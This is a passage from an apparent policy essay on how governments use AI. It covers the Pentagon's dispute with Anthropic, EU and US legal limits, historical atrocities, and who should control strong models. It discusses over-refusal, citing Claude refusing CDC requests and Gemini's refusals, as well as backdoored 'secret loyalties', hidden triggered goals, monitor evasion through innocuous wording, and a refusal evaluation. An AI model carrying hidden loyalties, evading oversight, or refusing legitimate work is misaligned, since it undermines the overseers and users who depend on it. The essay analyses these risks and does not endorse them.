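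A second argument concerned command in wartime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier essential to the military creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

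Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that the customer can then buy elsewhere.

The weakest part of the Pentagon's case is the word "lawful", because the executive branch makes the first judgement of what is lawful, sometimes in secret. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was treated as lawful for nine years, and a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had little ground to refuse to help. But the democratic argument still counts against Anthropic, because a company that can set limits can also remove them, as Anthropic did with most of its own.

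### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges to the two labels had to go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings also differed sharply.

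| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product, with or without malice |
| Could Anthropic tamper with Claude? | Not once the military had installed it | Yes, because it trains the model and could supply new versions |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
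| Result | Label and wider ban struck down | Label upheld, by two votes to one |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. An insistent supplier is hardly an adversary, but it might well be able to manipulate its own product. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and Lin's evidence on this point is strong. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael gave Anthropic's increasing hostility in the press as one reason to distrust it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

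The appeals court's view that Anthropic could influence Claude is harder to dismiss, since a developer could in principle train hidden behaviour into a model before delivering it. But Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model that nobody can fully inspect.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that the Washington ruling could reach far beyond AI. It asks whether a logistics company that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

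On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects this one to, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second label remains in force. The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and its contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if told to.

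Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in the court record.

### What other developers accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so the other companies presumably accepted some form of that clause.

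OpenAI says it accepted the clause's purpose without giving up the two limits. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI employee giving his own opinions on the blog Windows on Theory, writes that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data about Americans that anyone can buy. It also forbids the military to use the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. Barak admits that the military gave up little with this second promise, because a large model running on distant servers would be poorly suited to flying a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its signals. He thinks the models are more likely to eventually help people choose targets.

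The contract does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. For now, it excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and OpenAI's leaders have promised to announce any change.

Barak puts more trust in the safeguards than in the wording. OpenAI can run its own safety software around the model and place its own engineers with the customer. He argues that these safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it takes so many requests. If the software has a chance *p* of catching any one request, and an agency makes *n* requests, then

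chance of catching none = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing on each request, an agency that made 10,000 requests would escape notice about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that each request is a separate chance to notice. If every request looks like the same routine clerical task, software that misses the first will probably miss them all.

The public can check very little of this. OpenAI published excerpts of its contract, but outsiders cannot see how the military uses the models on classified networks. Ryan (2026, *When the Guardrails Come Off*) notes that no outsider can independently verify whether the safeguards work. Barak concedes that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw the military misuse a model would face much the same choice as Snowden.

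### How often models refuse

If neither the public nor the supplier can see how a government uses a model, the model itself might still refuse. Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios in which a government or company seeks undue control over people. The scenarios included mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of critics. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

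Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2, from a Chinese company, complied with nearly 80 per cent. All five complied more often when the wording was euphemistic. When asked to do ordinary programming on software with an obviously repressive purpose, all five complied almost every time.

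That last result matters most, because a ministry that wanted to track dissidents would probably ask for help with a database, not with persecution. It also weakens Barak's hope that safeguards will catch mass surveillance because of its sheer volume. However, Hall had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with those of human raters. He tested publicly available models without special instructions, so the results may not hold for the versions that governments get. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

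Hall wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, and wants laws and contracts to settle how the models should respond. Hall does not think models should simply refuse more. An official who asks for help with "citizen engagement scoring" might be planning a survey or a system of political punishment, and the model often can't tell which. Critics of refusal also argue that it would let a private company overrule an elected government.

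A model's refusals can also count against its supplier. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. The appeals court in Washington treated past refusals as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. If a developer built the law-following AI that O'Keefe and his colleagues recommend, its refusals might be used against the developer too.

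### Contract terms as a check on the state

Amodei and Michael negotiated the limits by email, without input from Congress or the public. The resulting terms protected Americans from mass surveillance but not foreigners. Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, by Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the company's right to refuse. But Guariglia objects to a few powerful people deciding in private how much surveillance the public faces.

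Anthropic also had no way to enforce its terms. It could not see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivery. A monitor in the government's version recorded how risky each prompt seemed, but Anthropic could not read the scores. This lack of access helped the company in Lin's court, because a supplier without access cannot sabotage a military operation. It also means that Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if somebody inside the government reported it. OpenAI may have more control under its arrangement, if its software and engineers work as Barak hopes.

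A supplier's refusal has more force when its rivals can't do the same job. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's announcement seemed to confirm this. The Pentagon formally replaced Anthropic quickly, but the military went on using Claude during the Iran war. In April, government officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding software vulnerabilities, and the NSA had reportedly begun using it.

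Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's annualized revenue in February. By May that revenue had more than tripled, to $47 billion. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. The ban on dealing with military contractors was a greater threat. Anthropic feared it would lose billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the government's measures. A smaller company that depended on federal contracts might well have given in.

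The August ruling struck down that wider ban but did not restore Anthropic as a supplier. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can still buy from other companies. An American company may therefore be able to criticise the government's use of AI without losing its private customers, but it can't stop the government from using a competitor's model for the purpose the company refused. Ryan wants technical reviewers with security clearances to check whether the safeguards work in classified systems, and Guariglia wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law.

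## What the law forbids governments to do with AI

Guariglia wanted legislators to set the limits, and in Europe they have partly done so. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans several uses of AI outright, for police forces and ministries as well as companies. But the act doesn't cover armies or intelligence services, and American law also has gaps. A government can often get around a legal ban by acting through a different agency or by buying data.

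### The bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists ten prohibited practices in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the text with the July 2026 changes. Four of them matter most for governments, while some others, such as the newly banned use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, have little to do with state power.

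- Public bodies may not use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city may not push a family down the housing queue because the father jaywalks.
- Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction depends solely on profiling or personality traits.
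- Nobody may use AI to build or enlarge a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV.
- Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes.

The scope of the ban on crime prediction depends largely on the word "solely". Police may still use AI to help assess whether someone was involved in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it. A police force that adds a quick human review to each profile will probably claim that it no longer relies solely on profiling. The February 2025 guidelines on such questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive, are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

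The act also bans AI that infers an individual's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data such as a face. The ban does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement, where a persecuted minority would most need protection. Chinese police, for example, have bought software that picks out Uyghur faces.

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, but border guards may use it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation in which several respondents asked to extend the ban to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need to do so because it had no evidence that the act's lighter rules for high-risk systems were failing. Such evidence could hardly exist, because those rules had not yet started to apply.

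### When police may use live facial recognition

Police may use live facial recognition in public to find a missing person or a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In every case, they must follow four steps.

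1. The country must have passed its own law allowing the practice. Without one, the ban has no exceptions there.
2. The police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use and limit its time, place and targets. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If they lose, they must stop and delete the results.
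4. The police must notify two regulators, which send the Commission yearly totals.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they may not arrest anyone because of a match alone.

The ban covers only live matching. If police film a demonstration and run the faces through a database the next day, the act classes the system they use as high-risk rather than prohibited. The act will restrict such searches too, but the July 2026 changes postponed those restrictions until December 2027. Until then, the main limit is data protection law, which lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

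### Who enforces the bans

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. Each country names its own enforcement bodies, called market surveillance authorities. For AI systems used by police, border agencies and courts, the enforcement body must be the data protection authority or one with similar independence, according to the article quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). Many governments were slow to choose. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, 21 of the 27 countries had not submitted a law to implement the act. In May 2026 the Commission reported that countries were still choosing their authorities.

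Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. But few people will know that a police force has used a banned system on them, and police register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

Penalties are much weaker for governments than for companies. A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*. But each country decides how far its regulators can fine its public bodies. The EU's own institutions can be fined at most 1.5 million euros, according to the law firm CMS.

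The bans do not apply equally everywhere in the EU either. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the police bans have a different legal basis from the rest. Denmark and Ireland therefore have partial opt-outs from them.

### The national security exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private contractor working for an intelligence service gets the same exemption as the service itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to each country and that international law is better suited to regulating war.

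The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If the police also use an army's tracking system, the act covers it. But the line between national security and law enforcement is hard to find, because the act's definition of law enforcement includes "preventing threats to public security". A counterterrorism unit that watches a separatist party could plausibly claim to protect either national security or public security. A minister who wanted to avoid Article 5 would therefore have a reason to give the work to the intelligence service.

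*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a country cannot escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security, and that governments may not make telephone companies hand all their customers' records to the security services. If a country faces a serious threat, it may order the companies to keep the records for a limited time, subject to court review.

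The act also does little about exports. It defines placing a system on the market as supplying it within the EU, so a European company could sell a foreign police force a system that it could not sell at home. The company might still need an export licence under separate rules on surveillance technology.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires countries to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, to give people a way to contest decisions, and to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It does not itself ban any particular use.

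The treaty's exemptions are similar to the AI Act's. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions, but countries already had that duty.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. China has not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more countries must ratify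 it, including at least three members.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He means that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change their laws at once, though signing commits them not to defeat the treaty's purpose before they ratify it. Even once the treaty is in force, no court will hear complaints under it, and the parties will report to a conference of their own representatives. On the day Britain signed, critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement.

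### American limits on searching and buying data

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Its main limit on surveillance is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a business, such as the numbers they dial. The secret surveillance court relied on that doctrine when it approved the bulk collection of telephone records.

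*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, almost 13,000 points, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. By five votes to four, the justices ruled that police need a warrant for a week or more of such records, because they reveal so much about a person's life and nobody can avoid creating them. The court called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection for national security.

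The government had compelled Carpenter's phone companies to hand over the records. Agencies can also buy data, and several have argued that they don't need a warrant to do so. A 1986 law forbids telephone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most apps and data brokers. An app can record a phone's location and sell it to a broker, who sells it to an agency. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden that it had bought location data from American phones and searched it five times in two and a half years without warrants, because it did not think *Carpenter* applied. The NSA later admitted buying records of Americans' internet use.

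Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans by analyzing data it buys. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon rules this out, but federal law has no general ban on it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a court order before buying data that they could otherwise obtain only with one. The Senate never voted on the bill, and its supporters want the same rule in any renewal of section 702.

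### American rules for soldiers and agencies

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Robots in army service would presumably count as part of the army. The largest exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president send troops against a rebellion or when he judges that ordinary law enforcement has failed. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the 1878 law in Los Angeles, and the government appealed. Federal law also allows the military to give the police information it gathers during its normal work.

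Civilian agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. If AI is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, keep human oversight and offer an appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements, and the memorandum exempts national security systems.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive is internal government policy, so a new administration can rewrite it without Congress.

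The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would write limits like Anthropic's into law. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, to monitor Americans in bulk and to launch nuclear weapons. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that Guariglia asked a House subcommittee in June for strong and clear safeguards on government AI. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

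### Rights that no emergency suspends

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency. Article 4 lists the rights they may never suspend, which include

- the right not to be arbitrarily killed,
- freedom from torture and cruel treatment,
- freedom from slavery, and
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

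Privacy, free speech and peaceful assembly are not on the list, so a government may restrict them in an emergency as far as the situation strictly requires. Freedom from arbitrary detention isn't on it either, although the UN committee that interprets the treaty holds that detainees must always be able to challenge their detention in court. The treaty therefore protects people much less against surveillance than against what a government might do with the results.

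The covenant forbids an order to shoot peaceful demonstrators whether a conscript or a robot would carry it out. But China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, and the United States has ratified it but declared that people cannot enforce it directly in American courts. Neither country lets individuals complain to the UN committee. In Europe, people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. It allowed bulk interception but required independent approval and supervision.

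### Testing the rules on two programmes

The European and American rules don't apply to police in Xinjiang. But suppose an EU country and the United States each built a platform like Xinjiang's and also collected everyone's telephone records, as the NSA did.

| Rule | Platform like Xinjiang's | Bulk telephone records | Who could bring a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Forbids parts of it, but exempts it if only for national security | Exempts | Anyone, by complaint to a regulator |
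| Council of Europe convention | Would require safeguards, but exempts national security | Exempts | Nobody, since it is not in force |
| Fourth Amendment | Forbids warrantless phone searches and long-term phone tracking; does not clearly forbid buying data | Unsettled | A person who can show that the government searched them |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Forbids soldiers to make the arrests, with exceptions | Does not apply | Prosecutors, or a state or person the deployment harms |
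| White House memorandum | Permits, with testing and appeals | Exempts | Nobody directly |
| Autonomous weapons directive | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nobody |
| Human rights treaties | Forbid torture, forced sterilisation and arbitrary detention | Permit only with safeguards | Individuals in Europe, but not in the United States |

A European police force could not lawfully run the Xinjiang platform as it stood. Sending people to camps because of their electricity use or foreign phone calls looks like social scoring, and scanning every face at a checkpoint goes far beyond a search for one suspect. But the force could keep much of the platform. Checking a person's face against their own identity card is not banned, and neither is scanning the card. The act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that raises an alert when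 the buyer of petrol does not own the car. Much of what Human Rights Watch found in the Xinjiang app worked that way, so part of the platform might not count as AI.

In the United States, the Constitution would restrict the camps more than the files. Detainees would have the right to make the government justify their detention to a judge, unless Congress suspended that right, which it may do only in a rebellion or invasion. Constitutional protections have failed before. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944 and did not repudiate that decision until 2018.

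The AI Act would not cover the NSA's telephone-records programme, because the programme's purpose was national security and following calls from one number to the next needs no AI. The Court of Justice's older privacy rulings, however, would forbid an EU government to make telephone companies hand over everybody's records. In the United States, Congress banned that kind of bulk collection in 2015 but did not stop agencies from buying other data in bulk.

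The case of Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego taxi driver whom the records helped to identify, shows how hard it is to challenge a secret programme. He learned only after his conviction that the NSA had used his telephone records, when officials cited his case to defend the programme after Snowden disclosed it. In 2020 a federal appeals court agreed that the collection had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld his conviction because it found that the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

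## The cases compared, and what they imply for who controls AI

Because the law leaves governments a lot of room to act, much depends on who holds the strongest AI systems and who else can intervene. The table compares the historical killings and the two surveillance programmes on the same five questions.

| Case | Who gave the order | Who carried it out, and could they refuse? | Technology | Deaths | What ended it |
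|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Leopold demanded revenue and companies set quotas | Sentries and soldiers, who risked punishment if output fell | Rifles, steamboats | Population fell by 1.2–10 million, mostly not through violence | Foreign exposure, Belgian annexation |
| Józefów, 1942 | "The highest authorities", through Major Trapp | Police reservists, who could refuse at little risk | Rifles, then trains to Treblinka | 1,500 in the village | Hardly any Jews remained in the area |
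| Tokyo, 1945 | General LeMay, with Washington's support | Bomber crews, few of whom refused | B-29s, napalm | 84,000–100,000 in one night | Japan's surrender ended the wider campaign |
| Kenya, 1952–60 | Governor Baring, with cabinet approval | Soldiers, police and Home Guard; a few officials resigned | Camps, barbed wire | 11,503–300,000; probably about 50,000 | Rebel defeat, then the Hola scandal |
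| Indonesia, 1965–66 | Suharto's army | Soldiers and militias; some commanders chose arrests | Lorries, radios, lists of names | About 500,000 | The Communist Party no longer existed |
| Beijing, 1989 | Party and military leaders | Soldiers; General Xu refused and went to prison | Guns, armoured vehicles | About 300 to several thousand | The army cleared the square |
| Leipzig, 1989 | Nobody ordered troops to shoot | Police, soldiers and militia, many of whom stayed away | Television, which helped the protesters | None | Commanders backed down |
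| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 | Shoko Asahara | Devoted followers, for whom refusal was dangerous | Sarin | 22 | Police raids |
| American telephone records, 2001–15 | President Bush, later a secret court | NSA staff and telephone companies; Qwest declined | Databases | None known | A leak, a court ruling and Congress |
| Xinjiang, from 2016 | Regional party leaders | Police and officials; Wang Yongzhi released inmates and was punished | Cameras, phone data, the IJOP platform | No reliable count | China says the camps emptied in 2019 |
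| El Fasher, 2025 | Probably senior RSF leaders | RSF fighters, with no known refusals | Guns, drones | Over 6,000 documented; perhaps over 60,000 | No outside force stopped it |

### What the cases share

Eight of the eleven cases took place in a war or in what the government treated as an emergency. The exceptions are Aum's attacks; the Congo, where the motive was money; and Leipzig, where nobody died. But the table can't show how often an emergency leads to killing, because it leaves out emergencies that ended peacefully. Only 35 of the 126 crises in Harff's study led to genocide or politicide.

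No victim of government killing in the table could vote out the people responsible. A vote does not fully protect people, as Sri Lanka in 1989–90 shows, but far more victims had no vote. Americans whose telephone records the NSA collected could vote, but for years they did not know about the collection, so they could not consider it when voting.

Officials hid what they were doing when somebody with power might have objected. British ministers hid files on Kenya, American diplomats hid payments in Indonesia, and Leopold's staff burned the archives. The American air force did not need to hide the burning of Tokyo because the public approved of it, and RSF fighters filmed their own killings.

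Every government that ordered killing found enough people to do it. Refusals at Józefów and in Beijing saved few lives, if any. Leipzig is the only case where a shortage of reliable men helped prevent a massacre, and even there the leaders' hesitation mattered.

The time it took to correct an abuse varied widely. Belgium annexed the Congo 18 years after Williams published his open letter. Kenya's camps ran for six years before the deaths at Hola changed government policy, and the NSA collected telephone records for 14 years. In all three cases, people who had seen the evidence spoke out, and an institution outside the chain of command was able to act on it. Evidence from Xinjiang has leaked many times, but no court or legislature in China has acted on it. American newspapers reported the killings in Indonesia, but hardly anyone in power in Washington wanted them to stop.

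### What obedient AI would have changed

Each of these lines is an inference, since nobody can rerun the cases with machines.

- Congo: Guards that never hoarded cartridges would have given officers no reason to demand severed hands, but they would have enforced the rubber quotas more thoroughly.
- Józefów: The villagers would probably have died anyway, but a police force short of men could have attacked more villages at once.
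- Tokyo: Very little, because the crews obeyed.
- Kenya: Nobody would have resigned in protest, though ministers could no longer have blamed distant local staff.
- Indonesia: The army could have compiled its own lists of communists from the press, without an American diplomat's help.
- Beijing: The army might have forced its way in two weeks earlier.
- Leipzig: Honecker might have given the order to fire.
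- Aum: An expert system might have told the sect's chemists what was wrong with their sarin.
- Telephone records: The NSA would have needed fewer people with access to its files, and perhaps no Snowden.
- Xinjiang: No official would have quietly released 7,000 inmates.
- El Fasher: The killing would have been much the same, but investigators might not have had the fighters' own videos.

If these guesses are right, obedience itself would have added most where a government faced its own citizens or had something to hide from them, and least where the killers were already willing, which includes most of the deadliest cases.

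### Government control of the strongest models

Some people want the state to build and hold the most powerful AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A state monopoly would do the most to keep the strongest models away from a future group like Aum Shinrikyo, and a single project would not have to race against domestic rivals.

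Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, defend part of this programme but reject the monopoly. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a technology with both peaceful and military uses should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered viruses in the second group because a virus copies itself faster than anyone can develop a treatment. They also include attacks on power grids and waterworks, whose operators may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

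They therefore want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner said, and a chip could disable itself if it crossed an unauthorised border. Developers would check customers' identities and would not publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. (Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run it and remove its safeguards.)

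Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a national monopoly because rival powers would try to stop it before it succeeded. A rival that feared domination, or a loss of control over the AI, could hack the project, sabotage its power supply or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. At home, they prefer mandatory testing and clearer legal liability to nationalisation.

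That deterrent would do little to protect a government's own citizens. A foreign power might sabotage a project that threatened its survival, but it would have no such reason to attack the computers behind a platform like Xinjiang's. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish "responsible states" from rogue actors, by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. The United States, Britain and China would presumably all count as responsible, and all three appear in the table.

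Forethought gives three reasons why a single project would make a coup more likely.

1. Nobody outside would know enough to detect a hidden loyalty in its systems.
2. With no competitors for customers, it would have less reason to share its best models.
3. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so one compromised system could affect them all.

### Open models for everyone

A developer can instead publish its models' weights, so that no ministry or company can cut off anyone's access. Of the four arrangements, this does the most to prevent a monopoly. Journalists and opposition parties could use the same models as the government. With such a model, Morel could have searched far more shipping records for evidence about the Congo.

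But an open model can't be recalled once it is published, and one with the necessary skills could permanently increase the number of people able to build a weapon that spreads by itself.

Open models also put fewer limits on states than their supporters hope. A security service can download a model, train away its refusals and run it where no supplier can monitor it. It would also own far more chips than most citizens' groups. A ministry running a million copies of a model would have much more power than a village association running one copy of the same model. An open model would have helped Morel more than the villagers facing ABIR's rifles.

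Forethought accepts that making every capability public would best prevent exclusive access, but recommends it only where this would not create other serious risks. It would share political strategy tools widely, give hacking tools to defenders first, and have several government bodies supervise military research.

### Private developers with usage limits

A company that runs its own model can refuse requests from a poisoner or a ministry, and can cut off access for either. Forethought considers contracts between developers and governments especially promising, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own.

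The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed a weakness in this idea. The government couldn't rewrite the terms, but it could change suppliers. Suppose each of *n* suppliers independently has a chance *r* of refusing a particular abuse. Then

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − *r*^*n*

chance that all of them accept = (1 − *r*)^*n*

If five suppliers each have an even chance of refusing, and decide independently, a government that needs only one of them will succeed 97 per cent of the time, while one that needs all five will succeed only 3 per cent of the time. Competition among suppliers therefore protects people only if the abuse requires the cooperation of several of them. Assuming independence is generous, since most of the large telephone companies cooperated under the same pressure after September 2001.

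Private control also raises the danger from company leaders. Forethought thinks they are the most likely source of secret loyalties, in which an AI is secretly trained to serve one person. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought a model that had it. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a trigger appears, but nobody has shown a scheme like this working outside an experiment.

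Developers also have a weak claim to decide which lawful requests to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google said it had not intended this. A similar error in a system that runs courts or benefits could do much more harm than an error in a picture.

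### Several holders and AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to set these limits. Under their proposal, AI agents would have to refuse illegal orders, as American soldiers must disobey some unlawful ones. The law would also keep an AI out of sensitive government posts unless its developer or user could show that it reliably obeyed the law, much as people with felony convictions generally cannot join the armed forces or the FBI.

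Legislators could place duties on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent, and enforce them through checks beforehand or liability afterwards. Liability is weak when governments use agents, as the example of the AI prison warden showed, so checks beforehand matter more there.

Law has an advantage over a developer's own values because people broadly agree on where to find it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. O'Keefe and his colleagues claim that law is the most legitimate source of values "in a republic". Most of the governments in the table were not republics with free elections, and several used law as a tool.

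- An AI bound to follow the law would have refused Asahara's orders, and probably the Indonesian army's killings without trial.
- In Kenya it would have refused to beat prisoners to death, but not to detain people without trial, which the emergency regulations allowed.
- It would probably have collected Americans' telephone records for nine years, because a secret court had approved the orders.
- In Xinjiang it might at first have refused to fill the camps, since no prosecutor or court had approved the detentions. But the regional government rewrote its regulations in 2018 to authorise them.
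- In the Congo, Leopold made the law.

Laws written for people may also fit machines badly. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), an act that is harmless when a person does it can cause damage when AI does it at great speed or scale, as when many trading agents learn to evade rules against market manipulation. Similarly, a police officer may lawfully follow someone down a street, but a million agents doing the same could track a whole city without any one of them breaking a rule. The proposal is still new. More than forty scholars discussed it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

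Forethought also wants AI to follow the law, but adds safeguards that would still matter if a ruler changed the law or interpreted it to suit himself.

- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through human officers or need several people's approval, and a court might have a veto.
- Autonomous weapons might never fire on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could confront an uprising.
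- The army should buy from several developers, and its weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.
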